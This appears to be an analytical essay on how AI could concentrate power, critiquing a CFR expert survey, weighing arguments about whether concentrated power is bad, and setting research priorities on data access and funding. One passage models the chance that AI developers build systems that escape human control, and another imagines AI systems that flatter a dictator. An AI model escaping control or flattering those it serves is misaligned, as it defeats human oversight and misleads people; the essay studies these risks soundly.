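The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked experts what they expect AI to do to the world order by 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses received between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and from institutes in its international network. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research. Brandt and Segal say the sample is not representative.

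Respondents agreed that governance would be weak. More than 80% expected countries' AI rules to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI. They split over how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, with 46% expecting a few and 54% expecting dozens. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale.

The small majority for dozens of actors depends on the respondents' ages. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% forecast concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over. The youngest of these groups had 65 people and the oldest had 95. If those sizes had been swapped, the respondents would have split almost exactly in half.

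Respondents could also misunderstand the survey's wording. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked people to move a slider between "2-3 actors" and "dozens of actors", so someone who expected eight had to guess where eight belonged. It defines leverage as any mixture of independent economic, political and military power, and groups companies with civil society organisations, armed groups and criminal networks. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 75% expect such non-state actors to gain leverage over states. A respondent thinking of OpenAI and one thinking of a militia would both count towards that figure.

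The same summary says in a heading that power is already shifting from states to AI developers. The evidence it gives is these forecasts and the presence of AI company leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. Their attendance shows that the companies had access to heads of government, but not that the companies changed what any government did.

A survey of this kind records what people believe. All 362 respondents could change their forecasts after reading an alarming article, even if no company or state had gained power. V-Dem also relies on experts, but asks them to rate existing institutions.

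Forecasts can still be useful, because officials act on what they expect and respondents' views about particular events suggest hypotheses. For example, 43% of respondents thought a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities, which is a possible drawback of an agreement meant to make AI safer. CFR could also ask questions that it can later score, such as how many companies will have a model within five points of the leader on Epoch's index at the end of 2028. After a few rounds, readers could see which respondents forecast most accurately.

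### Is concentrated power bad?

Most people who work on extreme concentration of power assume that it would be bad. Hadshar finds the question of whether they are right less pressing than her other two, and admits that her own reasons for thinking it would be bad are "woolly". They combine common sense with a dislike of how a universe with a single dominant actor feels.

80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that the course of events may depend on the whims of people who happened to want to be dictators. A seizure of power also selects for people willing to break rules and harm opponents. Even under a kind ruler, people would have no way to correct his mistakes, whereas voters can remove a government that makes bad ones. Seth Lazar would add that a good purpose does not give anyone the right to rule.

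Hadshar also mentions an argument for concentrating power, which is that it may be the only way to prevent an AI takeover. Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of building a system that escapes human control. With ten developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a single developer. But a developer with no competitors might be more careless, and nobody outside could check its work. Governments could also jointly limit who may build the most advanced systems without letting any one government control those systems. The argument therefore supports restricting dangerous AI more than it supports handing power to one actor.

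Another argument Hadshar describes, that any dictator would eventually reflect on morality and pursue what is good, seems far too optimistic. People usually revise their views when somebody challenges them, but a dictator could surround himself with flatterers and AI systems that agree with him. Hadshar notes that a dictator might also have very unusual values, or never reflect at all.

A commenter on her post is hopeful for a different reason. The commenter argues that most people run out of things they want for themselves, so someone who controlled vast resources would use most of them according to their concern for others. That may be true of wants like houses and holidays, but it is less convincing for a ruler who wants obedience or glory, or wants everyone to share his religion.

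The number of powerful people may also matter because of *moral diversity*, the variety of values among those who hold power. Suppose one person in 10,000 would put great resources to far better use than anyone else, and the others would let them. Suppose also that one in a million would destroy everything if they had the power to do it. If power-holders are a random sample of humanity, the chances are:

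| People with power | At least one would use resources far better | Nobody would destroy everything | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% | almost 100% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 37% | 37% |

The best number in this example is around 50,000, but it comes entirely from the two invented rates. If only one person in a billion were that destructive, a million power-holders would be safer than the 50,000 in this example. People who seize power together also tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 members of one party may hold fewer distinct values than 100 strangers. The calculation also ignores what it is like to be ruled, so it gives a high score to a world in which 50,000 people decide everything and eight billion have no say.

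Despite these problems, the argument affects what researchers should study. If one ruler would be much worse than a large elite, deliberate seizures of power deserve the most attention, because a single person is unlikely to end up in charge any other way. If an unaccountable elite of 50,000 would be nearly as bad, gradual losses of influence matter about as much. Part of the disagreement is factual, and historians could examine whether rulers who escaped all checks became more or less open to criticism.

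### Access to data and money

Companies and governments hold most of the data these studies need, including contracts, records of how people use AI, and logs of what agents did. Existing programs already give researchers safe access to similarly sensitive data. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study certain risks. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential business records in secure facilities, and its staff check the results before researchers can take them out.

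Longview suggests that governments could treat chat logs and agents' records as official documents that they must keep. Such a rule would make the benefits study much easier. But complete logs would also help a ruler monitor his own officials, and they would contain applicants' private details. Longview therefore suggests limiting what the logs may be used for and having judges control who sees them.

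Companies could share data voluntarily, but researchers would need the right to publish whatever they found. Otherwise readers would see only the results a company was willing to release. Researchers should also register their analysis in advance and let a second team repeat it.

The same problem arises when companies employ the researchers. Dean's *These Parchment Barriers* launched a blog for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which regards concentration of power as the most serious long-run risk from AI. He opens with the danger that states will no longer need soldiers, officials or ordinary taxpayers, and says that he speaks only for himself. OpenAI has an interest in whether people worry more about states or about companies. Readers can still judge Dean's argument by its premises, but they couldn't check a finding based on data that only OpenAI held.

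Independent funders influence research too. Longview wanted proposals on extreme concentration of power, not existing inequalities, with useful results in months rather than years. These conditions are reasonable for a funder with a specific aim, but if most funders set them, few people would study the power AI companies have now, and studies that follow an agency for five years would be hard to fund. Public research councils could fund both kinds of work.

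### Which questions come first

The most urgent task is to record how things work before AI changes them. If nobody measures how an agency's caseworkers make decisions before it starts using AI, no later study can recover that information. Researchers should therefore start collecting data on decisions, contracts and switching times now, even before they agree on how to analyse it.

Next, researchers should find out how many people a government or army still cannot function without. Evidence that AI can't replace those people would weaken the arguments about both coups and gradual disempowerment. Researchers should also study early on whether officials would notice a company's lead and whether citizens can still judge what others think, because most proposed safeguards require someone to notice the danger in time.

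Researchers need some of these answers before they can assess the relative importance of the three routes, as Hadshar asks, because a comparison made today would rest mostly on guesses.
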